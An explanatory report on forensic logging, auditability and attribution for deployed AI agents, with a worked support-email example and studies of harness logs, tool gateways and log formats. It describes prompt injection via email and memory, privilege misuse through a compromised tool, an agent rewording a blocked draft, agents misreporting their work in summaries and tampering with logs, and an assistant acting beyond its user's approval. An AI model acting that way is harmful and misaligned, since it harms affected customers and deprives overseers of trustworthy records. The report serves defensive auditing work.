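# Forensic logging and accountability for deployed AI agents

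## AI agents and why their actions need a record

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, process documents and write software, and individuals use them for errands such as bookings. Agents can send messages, change files and spend money, and they sometimes do so wrongly. Someone then has to establish what the agent did, why, on whose authority, and who is responsible for the harm. Forensic logging means keeping records good enough to support that investigation.

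The word "agent" has no settled definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority acknowledges this in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree, from an image classifier, which has little, to a system that plans and books a holiday, which has a good deal. The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom add in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents work on underspecified objectives. This matters for accountability because a person who tells an agent to clear an inbox has chosen the goal but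 left the steps open, so the instruction alone rarely shows who or what chose a harmful step.

### How a run proceeds

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, assembles the input, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "agent = model + harness" as the most popular definition of an agent.

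A run begins when the harness puts a goal into the model's context (the text the model can read at that point), along with standing instructions and any other material the developer has chosen to include, such as notes from earlier conversations. The model reads the context and writes an output. If the output contains a tool call (a request to run a function outside the model, such as a database query or an email), the harness runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the updated context and writes again. In coding agents, and in the robot-controlling agents that *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes, the run ends when the model writes a response with no tool call, and that response reports the outcome. A trace is the ordered record of a run, including its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. Many models also write out their working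 before they answer or act, and that text is called the reasoning trace.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this loop as the test of whether a system is an agent. A system without it does not qualify, because it cannot try one approach, look at the result and try another.

The harness is a convenient place to record what an agent does. The model sees only its context, and the harness decides what goes into it, so everything the model read during the run and every request it made passed through the harness. Records kept there don't cover what the database or the mail service did internally after receiving a request. The agent's closing text is also model output, so an investigator has to check the agent's account of its work against the tool calls.

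### An email to the wrong customer

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) begins its argument with an office agent that emails out information it should not have disclosed. A similar failure could happen in customer support. Suppose a company uses an agent to answer its support inbox, and an email arrives with a question about an order. The agent reads the email, queries the customer records and sends a reply containing a different customer's name, address and order history. The recipient reports this the next day. The company's application log shows a successful database query and, shortly afterwards, an email that the mail service accepted.

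Very different events could have produced those two log lines. The database may have returned the wrong record, or the model may have confused two customers with similar names. The sender of the incoming email may have included text meant to extract someone else's data. Or a policy check may have blocked the agent's first draft, after which the agent reworded it and an employee approved the second. Nian and colleagues use almost exactly that last sequence to argue that an auditor who sees only the final query and the final email cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or got around one.

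### The parties

Six parties can have a part in such an event, and each tends to hold a different piece of the evidence.

| Party | Role | In the support case | Evidence it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model | An AI company | Text going into and out of the model, if it hosts the model and keeps logs |
| Agent developer | Builds the harness, writes instructions, connects tools | A software supplier | Code, instructions and version history; sometimes full traces |
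| Deployer | Puts the agent to use under its own authority | The company with the inbox | Inputs and outputs of each run, its own rules and approvals |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The support employee who set it to work on the inbox | The task as given |
| Tool provider | Runs a service that the agent calls | The database and email vendors | Requests to its own service, and the replies |
| Affected outsider | Suffers harm without having used the agent | The customer whose data leaked | Often only the harm itself |

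Writers divide these roles differently. Chan and colleagues count both the firm that trains a model and the firm that builds software around it as developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates the two, and it makes agent developers responsible for designing logs and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting them. The separation is useful because many companies buy their agents. Reid and colleagues describe specialist suppliers that provide agents as a service, often with engineers who work inside the customer's organisation to tailor the agent. A single firm can also fill several of the roles.

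The user in this sense is the support employee who assigned the task, not the customer who wrote to the inbox. But the customer's words enter the same context as the company's instructions.

An agent can affect people who are easy to overlook because they are not party to any contract for it. An alert from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays an ABC News report of 10 August 2026 about an AI assistant that booked gym classes beyond the permitted timeframe. In the process, the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

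### Why ordinary logs fall short

Conventional business software follows a path that a programmer wrote in advance, so when a log records a failure at step seven, an engineer can read the code to see what that step does and what leads to it. An agent's code is mostly a loop that is the same for every run. The model's output determines the path at run time, and that output depends on what the tools return. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. Sometimes a request cap blocks its access to the order system, so it gives generic advice instead. Two customers with the same question can then get different answers even though the agent's code hasn't changed.

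Engineers already use distributed tracing to follow a request from one service to the next. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a counterpart for agents that reconstructs a decision path, meaning the prompts, retrieved text, tool calls, policy decisions and delegations that led to an action. In the support case, a request trace would show the agent contacting the database and then the mail service. A decision path would also show what the database returned and the model's input when it wrote the reply.

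Text from outside can change what an agent does. A support agent has to read incoming mail, and a model does not reliably distinguish material it should process from instructions it should follow. In prompt injection, an outsider exploits this weakness by placing instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Ezell and colleagues cite an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot by red-teamers, who are authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers used email to get malicious instructions into the agent's context and extracted sensitive user information without the user's knowledge.

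An accurate log can still mislead investigators after an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. Each action comes from a trusted agent identity, so the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The entries correctly name the agent that acted but omit what prompted the action, which is the information an investigator most needs.

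The evidence is also spread across several places. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them to protect users' privacy, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. According to Nian and colleagues, people and systems routinely copy agent output into tickets, reports and emails, which removes the details of how the agent produced it. When a deployment spans several vendors, each may have only part of the trace. Public sources do not supply the missing evidence. Ezell and colleagues note that AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as the reasoning trace.

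It is hard to say how poor the records of deployed agents are in practice. Nian and colleagues claim that operators of most deployed agent systems cannot say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy or who was responsible. However, their measurements come from a scan of six open-source projects, use security flaws as a proxy for poor records, and cover no commercial deployments. Reid and colleagues call attribution with a single agent a straightforward matter of record keeping and worry instead about systems of several agents. The customer-facing agents that companies described to them in mid-2026 were tightly scoped. Often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the full original context at each hand-off. A support agent of that kind is among the easiest to record. If its records turn out to be useless, the more likely reason is that nobody arranged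 to keep the trace, or that the supplier has it and the company does not.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, achieved when an auditor can tell whether the agent followed the rules and, if it didn't, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing means reconstructing the agent's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines auditability similarly, as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after execution. An audit trail consists of records kept and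 protected so that someone other than their maker can check what happened.

Suppose the company in the support case requires an employee to approve any message containing customer data before it goes out. An auditor checking the email must then find out whether anyone approved it. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule or broke it. Nian and colleagues call this third outcome undecidable. They also prove the modest result that when every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the record whether the rule was followed, however many other events the log contains.

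They also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by their definition of accountability, which includes determining whether the system complied. The claim is too strong if accountability is defined more loosely. The company could apologise to the customer and pay compensation without learning why the email went out. But it could not show that a supplier was at fault, and it would have little idea whether the same thing might happen again. Auditability also does not guarantee accountability, since a company can keep an excellent record and never read it.

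Live monitoring means watching an agent's actions as they happen so that a person or a program can intervene, and it does not require a log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging service, where a moderation filter can delete a harmful message instantly whether or not the service stores the chat. In 2024, some cloud providers offered certain customers access to language models with real-time monitoring for abuse and no logging, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. An investigator who heard about a leak more than three days after it happened would have found no record of it there. Monitoring also catches only what someone can recognise as a problem at that moment, so it could miss a reply containing the wrong customer's address, which looks much like a reply containing the right one.

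Monitoring and auditing help each other. A monitor that intercepts a tool call before it runs can also record the call and the decision to allow or block it. But a monitoring dashboard does not necessarily make an agent's actions auditable, a point Nian and colleagues make against the view that existing engineering tools are enough. A dashboard can display every prompt and tool name without recording approvals or the caller's identity, or protecting the record from later alteration.

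### The investigator's questions

An investigator looking into the support email would want to know at least the following:

- What information left the company, when, and who received it?
- What had the agent read before it wrote the reply?
- Which query did it send to the database, and what came back?
- Did any text in the incoming email steer it?
- Did the agent make earlier attempts, did a control block them, and did a person approve the final one?
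- Did sending the email comply with the company's rules?
- On whose authority did the agent act, and through what delegation chain, meaning the sequence of people, agents and services that passed this authority along?
- Which component or organisation was responsible for the error?
- Is the record complete, and could anyone have altered it?
- What change would prevent a repetition?

The two lines in the company's application log contain part of the answer to the first question. Most of the other answers exist only if someone arranged beforehand to record them. This preparation is called forensic readiness.

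### Origins of the idea

The question of how to prevent a repetition comes from accident investigation, as does the idea of fitting a machine with a recorder. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*). Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed an equivalent for robots and autonomous systems and tied it explicitly to establishing accountability and responsibility. The 2022 paper turned the proposal into a draft standard, under which data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged a mock accident with a wearable robot. Volunteer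 investigators combined the recorder's data with witness interviews to work out what had happened, why, and how to stop it happening again.

Aircraft and car recorders overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives the usual capacity as 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft and as little as 30 seconds for a car. That suits a crash, which people notice at once. Harm from a software agent may surface much later. A hiring agent, for instance, might screen candidates unfairly for a year before anyone notices. Chan and colleagues argue that some logs may have to outlast the agent. Their 2024 paper assessed three measures for AI agents: identifiers that show whether an agent, and possibly which one, took part in an interaction; real-time monitoring; and activity logs, in which deployers and tool providers would record selected inputs and outputs. They offered these as options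 for further study and did not call for immediate adoption. In the May 2026 version of its framework, IMDA added logging and monitoring to its list of an agent's core components.

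## What to record and where to capture it

Forensic readiness for an agent depends on deciding, before an incident, which fields to store for each step of a run and which software should store them. The two decisions affect each other because some fields exist only briefly and in only one place.

### The fields of a usable record

Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence an investigator needs into three categories. Activity logs hold the agent's inputs and outputs. System documentation and access covers versions, settings, change histories and, in severe cases, access to the model itself. Tool information covers what each tool could do and what the agent did with it. They want activity logs for the filters, parsers and other parts of the harness as well as for the model, since a faulty filter can cause an incident even when the model did nothing unusual.

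In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to security incidents, where someone has attacked the agent. Drawing on input from 23 experts in academia and industry, they add three things to Ezell and colleagues' list: everything the agent reads from and writes to memory; the delegation chain and the trust boundaries it crosses; and the structure of any multi-agent system, with the messages sent inside it. They call the scheme preliminary and leave open which fields should be mandatory.

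**Versions.** A record needs the exact version of the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the harness, because a change to any of them can alter every run at once. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025 because of a change to its system prompt. An investigator with only the conversations would see the strange answers but not their cause. The record should also include settings such as the temperature and the random seed, which govern the randomness in a model's output, since an investigator may want to rerun the incident.

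**Full input.** Pustozerova and colleagues consider the agent's context even more important than the trace of what it did. An attacker's text may be gone from the context by the time anyone looks, so they want the whole context stored as the run proceeds. Many harnesses also change the context themselves, replacing older text with a summary when a run grows long (compaction). *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which compaction methods preserved on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If the record holds only the final context, an investigator can't tell whether the agent ignored an instruction or the harness deleted it.

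**Tool arguments and results.** A tool's name is nearly useless without a record of what the agent sent to the tool and what came back. Ezell and colleagues also ask for errors, the usage instructions the agent received, how it gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Pustozerova and colleagues would record the tools available to the agent separately from those it used. They also note that when an agent operates a screen, the log may show a click at certain coordinates, when the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve".

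**Memory.** Many agents keep notes from one run to the next. In an attack Shah and Kathrotia describe, a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the page's hidden instructions to memory, and later recalled them on other websites. A log of only the later session would show the agent acting on its own notes. Each memory entry therefore needs a pointer to its source, and the source has to be kept as long as the entry is. Pustozerova and colleagues accept recording just the version number for reference data that has one, but want a full copy of any memory the agent can write to.

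Nian and colleagues find that current traces rarely represent approvals, refusals and retries as identifiable events. A record should include the blocked attempt, the reason for the block, the changed attempt that followed, and the exact content that a person approved. It should also count how often the agent used each approval. Shah and Kathrotia warn that when an agent retries a step or resumes after a crash, software may issue new authorisation tokens and repeat an action that was approved only once. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for records of both the autonomy that the design allowed and the autonomy that the agent exercised, because a person who pressed "approve" on a piece of code played a different part from one who let the agent run unattended.

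**Delegation.** When one agent delegates to another, the log needs to record the originator, each hand-off and the identity under which each call ran. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A passes a task to agent B, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on and receives sensitive data. They show that a log can correctly name agent B as the caller but still be incomplete, because nothing in it links the call to agent A or shows that B chose the add-on during the run.

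Investigators need **timestamps** to put events in order and to join logs from different systems. Clocks on separate machines can disagree, which matters when investigators need to know which of two agents working in parallel acted first.

The record should also include reasoning traces, though they may not fully reveal the real cause of an action. Much of this material is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted logs in incident reports and having developers and deployers keep the complete logs for investigators who request them.

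### Five dimensions of auditability

A list of fields isn't enough to judge how good a log is, so Nian and colleagues start from what a defensible audit has to deliver. The audit's verdict covers an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence. They treat each of these five parts as a dimension, with two metrics for each.

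| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action Coverage Rate: share of policy-relevant steps that appear in the record at all. Record Fidelity: average share of the required fields present, over the steps that do appear |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle Phase Coverage: share of the run's phases that the record shows. Gap Burden: total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
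| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural Policy Decidability Rate: share of rules that the record can settle either way. Audit Detection Latency: time from a violation until the record suffices to establish it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution Completeness: share of steps with the full chain back to the originator. Attribution Chain Depth: average number of links recovered |
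| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Integrity Strength: a four-level scale from no protection to signed entries. Verification Cost: time needed to check the whole record |

The paired measures detect different failures. A log can have perfect coverage because it mentions every tool call, yet have near-zero fidelity because it omits all the arguments and results. A log that covers 90% of phases may lack one step or a thousand, depending on how long the missing phase was.

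Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of the ten metrics reach thresholds that the deployer sets. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, describe the quality of the audit and the resources it uses. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting the thresholds, so a company cannot yet use the definition to judge whether its logs are good enough. The scores also depend on who decides which steps count as policy-relevant. A company could raise its coverage by declaring fewer steps relevant, without recording anything more.

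### The support email as a log

In the support case from the previous section, a customer received someone else's details. This kind of mistake can happen without an attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a paper on open-source personal agents, lists sending information to unintended recipients among the common errors of agents that misread an ambiguous task.

Suppose the company has a second rule besides the one that an employee must approve any message containing customer data: replies may go only to the address that wrote in. A fairly good harness log of the run might look like this:

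| No. | Time | Actor | Action | Input | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Agent | Read email | Message 8841 | Full text, asking about order 58213; sender's address | Not required |
| 2 | 10:02:14 | Agent | Query order records | Order number 58213 | "1 record found"; no contents | Not required |
| 3 | 10:02:21 | Agent | Send email | Draft A in full; sender's address | Blocked: customer data | None |
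| 4 | 10:02:29 | Agent | Send email | Draft B in full; sender's address | Held for review: customer data | Pending |
| 5 | 10:09:38 | Employee 17 | Review email | Draft B | Review closed | Granted |
| 6 | 10:09:41 | Harness | Release email | Draft B; sender's address | Mail service accepted it | Granted |

If all six steps are policy-relevant, the Action Coverage Rate is 6/6 = 1, because every step appears in the log. If the auditor requires the time, actor, input and result of each step, plus the approval status of entries 3 to 6, only entry 2 is incomplete. Its result field contains a count instead of the record's contents, so it has three of its four required fields and scores 0.75. Record Fidelity is the average across the entries, (1 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6, or about 0.96.

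The log is missing the contents, the field an investigator would most want. Without them, nobody can tell from this log whether the database returned the wrong customer's record or the model took the details from somewhere else in its context. The Record Fidelity score still looks excellent because it weights every field equally.

The company's application log does far worse. It has one line for a successful query and one for an accepted email, so it covers two of the six steps, a coverage of 0.33. Each line gives only a time and a result, which are two of the four required fields for the query and two of the five for the email. The average of those fractions gives a fidelity of 0.45. The log doesn't contain enough information to show whether either rule was followed.

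The harness log shows that the run complied with both rules. Employee 17 approved draft B before it was sent, and it went to the address the original message came from. The company still disclosed one customer's data to another. The metrics cover only what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which are rules a machine can check from the record. To check a rule against disclosing another customer's data, someone would have to read draft B and know whose details it contained.

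If we delete the approval column, coverage stays at 1 and fidelity falls only to about 0.83, since entries 3 to 6 each keep four of their five fields. The log still shows an employee closing a review of draft B three seconds before the harness released it, but that doesn't establish that the employee approved it. The same entries would appear if the employee had rejected the draft and a software fault had released it anyway, or if the employee had closed the window without deciding and the harness had treated that as consent. An auditor can no longer tell whether the company followed its first rule, so the decidability rate drops from 2/2 to 1/2. The auditor also can't tell who is at fault, because employee 17 may have missed the error or the supplier's harness may have sent an email that nobody had approved.

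Nian and colleagues call this outcome undecidable, and their proof follows the same reasoning. An auditor can gather the fields a rule needs from any relevant entry, but if a field is missing from all of them and left no trace, later analysis can't restore it. The company might still find the decision in a ticket or ask employee 17, but then it is relying on evidence outside the log.

The log also has poor Attribution Completeness, though the approval column makes this easy to miss. It records who carried out each step but not the support employee who set the agent to work.

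### Four places to capture it

Software can record an agent's run at four main points, and each has its own blind spots.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All text entering and leaving the model; the model version and settings | Whether a requested call ran; approvals; what the tools did |
| Harness | The assembled context, compaction, memory, tool calls and results, retries, approvals that pass through it | What happens inside outside systems; actions by programs the agent started; state on the model provider's server |
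| Tool gateway (a checkpoint between harness and tools) | Each call with its arguments, the decision to allow or block it, the result | What else the model read; memory and compaction; calls that take another route |
| Target system (the database, the mail service) | What actually changed, and under which account | The task, the context and attempts that something blocked earlier |

In the support case, the model provider's logs would contain both drafts but wouldn't show which one was sent. That would be in the mail service's logs, which would have no trace of draft A. The harness can record most of what happened, but it depends on the mail service to confirm delivery. The provider's logs may also not exist. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which they don't store the data by default.

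Shah and Kathrotia of Google argue that even a harness log misses too much if it contains only prompts and tool calls. They built an add-on that writes a record whenever the harness moves information. It covers eight kinds of transfer: observing the environment, assembling the context, compacting it, writing to memory, merging memories, acting, rolling back to an earlier state, and delegating. Each record identifies the text that went in and came out, where the text originated, how far to trust it, any approval, and the checks the harness ran.

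They tested the add-on on 240 controlled runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval.

| Record | Faults caught | False alarms on clean runs | Exact faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry-style trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When Shah and Kathrotia removed the links between each piece of text and its source, the add-on found the exact step in only 48.3% of faulty runs. They chose the faults themselves, and all six types fall on transfers that their format covers, so the gap probably overstates the benefit in ordinary incidents. It is still easy to believe that there is some benefit, because a log of tool calls doesn't record when a summary drops a constraint.

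The extra records add little time or storage. Seven of the eight transfer types added a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds each, and the eighth, compaction, added 81.6. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, not counting the full text, which is stored separately. Archiving a thousand screenshots, however, takes hundreds of megabytes or more, and an investigator usually can't capture them again later because the page has changed.

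An agent's own summary cannot replace any of these records, because the model writes it from a context that may have lost material to compaction or gained an attacker's text. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every record because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the support case, the agent might have closed with "I answered the customer's question about order 58213", which leaves out the blocked draft and any sign of a problem. The summary is still worth keeping as evidence of what the user was told. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent may tamper with logs to hide what it did, which is a reason to keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

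Hostile text can enter a log even when the log is out of the agent's reach. Li and colleagues list distorted logs among the risks of attacker-controlled content. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which a single planted line, disguised as source information, defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness can prevent this by attaching the source label when a tool returns a result and ignoring any statement in the text about its origin.

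### A gate that logs calls before they run

A tool gateway can control tool calls as well as record them. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gateway that members of their group built. It intercepts each tool call after the model requests it and before it runs, extracts the text from the arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the deployer's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It also writes a signed log entry with the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision.

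Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the gate added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would not notice this delay, because a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. These figures exclude the time a reviewer takes when the gate holds a call for review, which was about seven minutes in the support log above.

The gate blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. With so few false alarms, the true rate for similar calls could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%. At 1.2%, an agent that makes a thousand calls a day would set off about twelve false alarms. It is hard to predict whether a company would see that rate, because the harmless calls were routine operations such as database lookups, file reads and text processing, and calls that send messages or move money are harder to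 classify.

The 48 attacks are even weaker evidence about real attackers, because the researchers selected them in advance and no attacker studied the gate and adapted to it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows a reporting scheme may design attacks that leave nothing visible in the reports. Nobody outside the group had replicated the result when Nian and colleagues wrote. The test does establish that recording every call in full before it runs need not slow an agent down. That answers the most common practical objection to thorough logging of tool calls, though not objections about privacy or storage.

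The gate recorded which component made each call and in which session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the call.

### How far practice falls short

People describe current practice more confidently than the evidence supports. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 security findings, 269 of which they rated critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

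The findings can stand in for poor records only if a project that neglects basic security is also unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That seems reasonable, but a project can keep an excellent log despite having an injectable tool, or keep no log even though its tools are secure. A raw count from such a scanner is also weak evidence. Only 134 of the 617 findings fell in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the group later scanned OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, with a newer version of the tool, automated sorting marked 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected the trust that OpenClaw deliberately places in its plugins, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects.

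In a more relevant study, summarised by Shah and Kathrotia, researchers replayed existing records of agent runs through a monitor that checks rules about sequences of events, such as whether approval came before an action. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor had to flag risky types of action instead. It caught most of the attack sequences but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. The records came from research benchmarks, whose makers had no need to satisfy an auditor, so companies may well keep better ones.

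Duraphe, a software engineer, writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that most enterprises assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, until they are in the middle of an incident. Duraphe may be right, but neither Nian and colleagues nor Shah and Kathrotia surveyed the logs of deployed commercial agents, and without such a survey the size of the shortfall is a guess. Nian and colleagues propose one modest remedy, an "Auditability Card" on which developers would disclose their answers to six questions about an agent system, one for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing.

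### Formats

Several vendors often hold records of parts of the same run, and a shared format would make those records much easier to join. The existing candidate formats either leave out important fields or have little authority as standards.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for tracing requests through software. Its conventions for generative AI describe model calls and tool calls as spans, which are timed units of work. According to Shah and Kathrotia, these spans carry timestamps, component roles and tool call identifiers. They don't record how trustworthy or sensitive a text is, what compaction removed, where merged memories came from or how often the agent used an approval. Developers can add these fields and still use existing tracing systems, so OpenTelemetry is a sensible base for a log, although following its conventions doesn't produce an audit trail.

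The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Duraphe calls the de facto standard for connecting agents to data sources, has deprecated its own logging feature. The feature let a tool server send log messages to the agent's side, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) marks it as deprecated from the version of 28 July 2026 and tells developers of new systems not to adopt it, but to write to standard error or use OpenTelemetry instead. The feature may be removed in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, according to the protocol's register of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Nothing within the protocol replaces it (Model Context Protocol, *Deprecated features*).

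This is less of a loss than it sounds, because optional server messages were never a complete account of what an agent did. The list of changes in the July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) includes a documented way to pass OpenTelemetry trace identifiers along with a request, which is arguably more useful to investigators. If the harness and the tool server both record the same identifier, an investigator can match their logs without guessing from timestamps. But the protocol does not require either of them to keep a log. Duraphe credits the same release with giving companies central control over which agents may reach which systems, but criticises the protocol for lacking built-in tracing and logging standards.

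*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for a dedicated logging format. It was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The format has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the session, the type of action, the outcome, the time and a link to the previous record. The August 2026 revision added a field showing whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif explains that a log written only afterwards could satisfy the first version of the format while giving no evidence that a policy check had stopped anything. The revision therefore requires software to record a refusal before the action could have run. It also treats records that an agent writes about itself as weaker evidence, and recommends a separate recording component for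 agents whose identity an outside authority has certified.

Compared with the fields above, the format has two serious gaps. The model's identifier is optional. More importantly, the format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores only hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text. This protects privacy but makes the log depend on a second store. If the support company had used this format, its log would contain only fingerprints of drafts A and B. If the company had also kept copies of the drafts elsewhere, an investigator could use the fingerprints to confirm that the copies matched the originals. Without copies, the company could show that an email had passed through but could not tell whose address was in it.

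The document has little official standing. Its header gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but that is only the author's aim. The IETF's tracker listed the March 2026 version, by Sharif alone, as an individual draft with no publication stream and no intended status as a published standard. The August revision expires on 19 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. It also competes with other IETF drafts. One proposes an architecture for linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution across audit records from different systems. Another, *AGTP-LOG* (2026), has the log's operator sign each entry so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. A company that wants usable records now has to choose its own fields, and it can make switching easier later by keeping the full text and sending its records through OpenTelemetry.

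## Linking an action to an agent, a user and a company

The first four entries in the support company's harness log list the actor as "Agent". Several copies of the software were running that morning, and the label doesn't show which copy acted, which model it ran on, which employee set it to work or which supplier built it. An investigator has to answer these four questions separately because the evidence for each comes from a different place.

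| Question | In the support case | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software instance acted? | One of perhaps twenty copies working through the inbox | An identifier that the harness assigns to each run |
| Which model and version drove it? | Whichever model the supplier had connected that day | The exact version, from the harness's or model provider's log |
| Whose authority did it use? | The support employee's, within limits set by the company | A credential containing the person's identity and the permissions |
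| Which organisation stands behind it? | The company with the inbox, and behind it the supplier | A registration or signing key tied to a legal entity |

No single identifier covers all four. A supplier can replace the model without changing the agent's name, and one model version may run thousands of agents for unrelated companies. The last question can also have more than one correct answer, since a deployer and a developer may both be responsible for the same agent. An identifier can't settle which of them is liable, because that is a legal question.

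### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

Many companies run software under service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. Suppose the support company's agent, billing script and newsletter tool all send mail through one such account. The mail service records the same sender for all three. An investigator can try to tell them apart by time and network address, but two copies of the agent working on one server in the same minute may look identical. Cancelling the account's credential to stop a misbehaving agent also stops the invoices and newsletters.

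If a user gives an agent their password, or lets it work in a browser where they are already signed in, the target system records the agent's actions as the user's. Nobody can tell from that log whether the user or the agent acted. A user could blame the agent for a purchase they regret, and a company could blame the user for something its agent did.

Letting an agent use a person's login can cause harm as well as hide it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it access to every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it writes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the login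 had shown what kind of software was connecting, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

### Authenticated delegation

South and colleagues want an outside service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions the agent is using. They call this authenticated delegation and build it from two widely used systems. OAuth 2.0 lets a person allow one service to use data held by another, as when an online calendar reads an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds an ID token, a signed statement from a login provider about who the user is.

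Their proposal works as follows:

1. The user logs in to the provider, which issues the usual ID token.
2. The user registers the agent with the same provider. A vendor's software could do this in the background when the user creates the agent. An agent-ID token then carries the agent's unique identifier and, if the parties want it, documentation of its capabilities and limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token. This contains references to the other two tokens, the permissions granted, and conditions such as an expiry time or a way to revoke it.
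4. The agent presents its credentials to a service, which checks them before granting access.

The delegation token can also include an address for logs, so the service can record what the agent did with its permission. The agent-ID token could help identify the model, but only if the vendor updates the token whenever the model changes.

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the user's key approved the delegation, but not that the user read the permissions. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who are often asked for approval grant it without looking.

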